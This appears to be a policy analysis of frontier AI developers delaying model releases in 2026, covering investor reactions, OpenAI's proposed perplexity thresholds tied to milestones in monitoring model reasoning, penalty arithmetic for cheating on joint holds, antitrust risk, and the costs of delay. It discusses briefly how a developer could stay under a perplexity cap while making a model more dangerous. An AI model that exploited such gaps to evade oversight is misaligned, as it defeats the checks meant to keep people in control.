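Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run even though it had dropped a pledge to pause, and OpenAI paused training and then abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra. No law required either company to do this. Without the pledge, Anthropic is free to decide otherwise next time.

Both companies say these decisions hurt them competitively. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes "a real competitive cost" from its September pause. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that holding back Mythos from February to June 2026 probably used up much of a several-month lead. Neither company has published a figure that outsiders could check. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that its safety measures could slow it relative to competitors, but this is weak evidence because prospectuses routinely list a wide range of possible risks.

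Rivals kept releasing models in the same weeks. Freedom Bunker reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and that Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Kimi was 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one capability index, and according to Yeni Şafak it cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

But the companies that held models back also had new ones to sell. On 22 September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol within minutes of each other. OpenAI confirmed the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra six days later. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before Amodei's November essay. A hold is much easier for a company with a popular recent model, so these cases are weak evidence of what a developer would do if a rival had just overtaken it.

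#### How investors reacted

Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic went public. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% at the opening. They closed 15.9% higher at $106.45, but this rise alone does not show that investors reward caution.

Index funds also had to buy the shares that day because MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic at the close, and there was speculation about strong November revenue and a coming announcement on encryption. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* counts the delay itself as bad news for the shares. They kept rising until at least 3 December, when investors were expecting Anthropic to join the Nasdaq-100 index as well, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day*.

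Investors had also known since October that Anthropic had delayed pretraining by more than a month. Even if they had known nothing about the cost, its effect on the share price would have been hard to see. Six weeks at $100 million a week is $600 million, or about 0.05% of a company then worth some $1.2 trillion, and ten times that would still be only 0.5%. The rise does suggest that investors were not alarmed, which may make the next delay easier to announce.

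### Common thresholds

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman argue that shared standards would keep a cautious company from falling behind. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) notes that the proposal builds on an essay that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published eight days earlier.

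OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next piece. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a 50% chance would score −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Lower scores mean better predictions.

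The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki proposes developers agree not to pass a common perplexity limit until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring models, such as a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. It gives OpenAI's scores as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began solving open mathematics problems. OpenAI expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

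A common number would be harder to reinterpret under pressure than a phrase like "sufficiently minimize". But Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different test sets and training data, and that letting a model reason before it answers improves its abilities without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stop at 0.70 and keep making its model more dangerous through reinforcement learning. The other evaluations would have to detect this, and they have the usual weaknesses.

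Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's scores, because the test text comes from its internal code, as Infocom points out. An independent body could keep a secret collection of recent text and run every developer's models on it. That would make the scores comparable but would not fix the problem with reasoning.

The proposal is at an early stage. It has no numerical limit, timetable or enforcement body, and The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to it. Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

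In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also proposed common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, so that developers would have time for safety work without losing their commercial position. By November he was asking for these limits in law, and wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He is probably right, because a voluntary agreement is most likely to fail when one company is about to fall behind, which is also when it is most needed.

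### Enforcement and competition law

Suppose several developers agree to hold their models until each meets a standard, and one releases five weeks early by falsely claiming to have met it. If each week of early release is worth $100 million, it gains $500 million. If there is a 50% chance that somebody discovers the false claim, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion to make cheating unprofitable.

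Few existing penalties are that large. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which is less than two hours' worth of delay in this example. The EU AI Act's maximum of 3% of turnover would come to about $1 billion for Anthropic, based on the $35 billion of annual revenue that thezvi reports. But the Commission could impose that fine only for breaking the Act, not for breaking a private promise between companies.

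A joint promise to delay products could also break competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe work, but the Court refused to accept the dangers of competition as a justification for the ban.

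Regulators have reason to be suspicious of rivals who cooperate for the public good. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint programme on exhaust pollution to delay introducing equipment that would reduce it. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could likewise use a common standard to avoid competing on safety, and Mark Zuckerberg has warned against a "cartel".

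Companies probably face less legal risk if they share test methods and incident reports and then decide separately when to release. Agreeing on launch dates or waiting periods is much riskier. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could provide that support by setting the waiting period itself or by exempting a narrow, supervised agreement.

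An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Freedom Bunker cites Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers did not wait, a joint five-week hold would use up about a tenth to a fifth of that lead. One such hold seems acceptable, but holding every model that long might not be.

### What a hold delays

A hold also keeps people from benefiting from a new model. OpenAI lists scientific discovery, medical treatments and defence against cyberattacks among the reasons to keep building. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure. Researchers can keep using older models during a hold, which reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it.

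A model's defensive uses can considerably shorten the delay that a hold justifies. Suppose a new model would let defenders prevent $150 million of damage a week. The total cost of delay rises from $100 million to $250 million a week, so a hold with an expected saving of $500 million justifies a delay of up to two weeks instead of five. Early access for vetted defenders, as in Project Glasswing, can recover much of that benefit while the public release is on hold.

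Some critics think developers exaggerate the danger. Tech Trenches points out that this year's warnings have repeatedly come within days of a product launch or fundraising event, though its writer admits he cannot prove anyone planned this. David Sacks argues that if Amodei really believed frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. Both arguments are about motives, and a company can profit from a true warning. They are better reasons to demand evidence from developers than to assume the risk is small.

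More cautious sceptics focus on the evidence. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research. The think tank IFP examined their case and found real evidence of rapid progress towards such automation, but concluded that much less is known about how far it would speed up AI development or what risks it would pose. IFP still thought some preparation was justified.

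If the chance of a $50 billion defect is 0.2% instead of 2%, the calculated hold falls from five weeks to half a week, and developers cannot reliably determine by testing which figure is right.

The uncertainty matters much less once the developer has found a defect. If a known defect would cause only $1 billion of damage, and the hold has a 50% chance of leading to a repair, the expected saving is again $500 million. OpenAI had evidence of this kind when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A 2% risk that nobody can confirm can justify an equally long hold, but it is much easier to dismiss when a rival launches.
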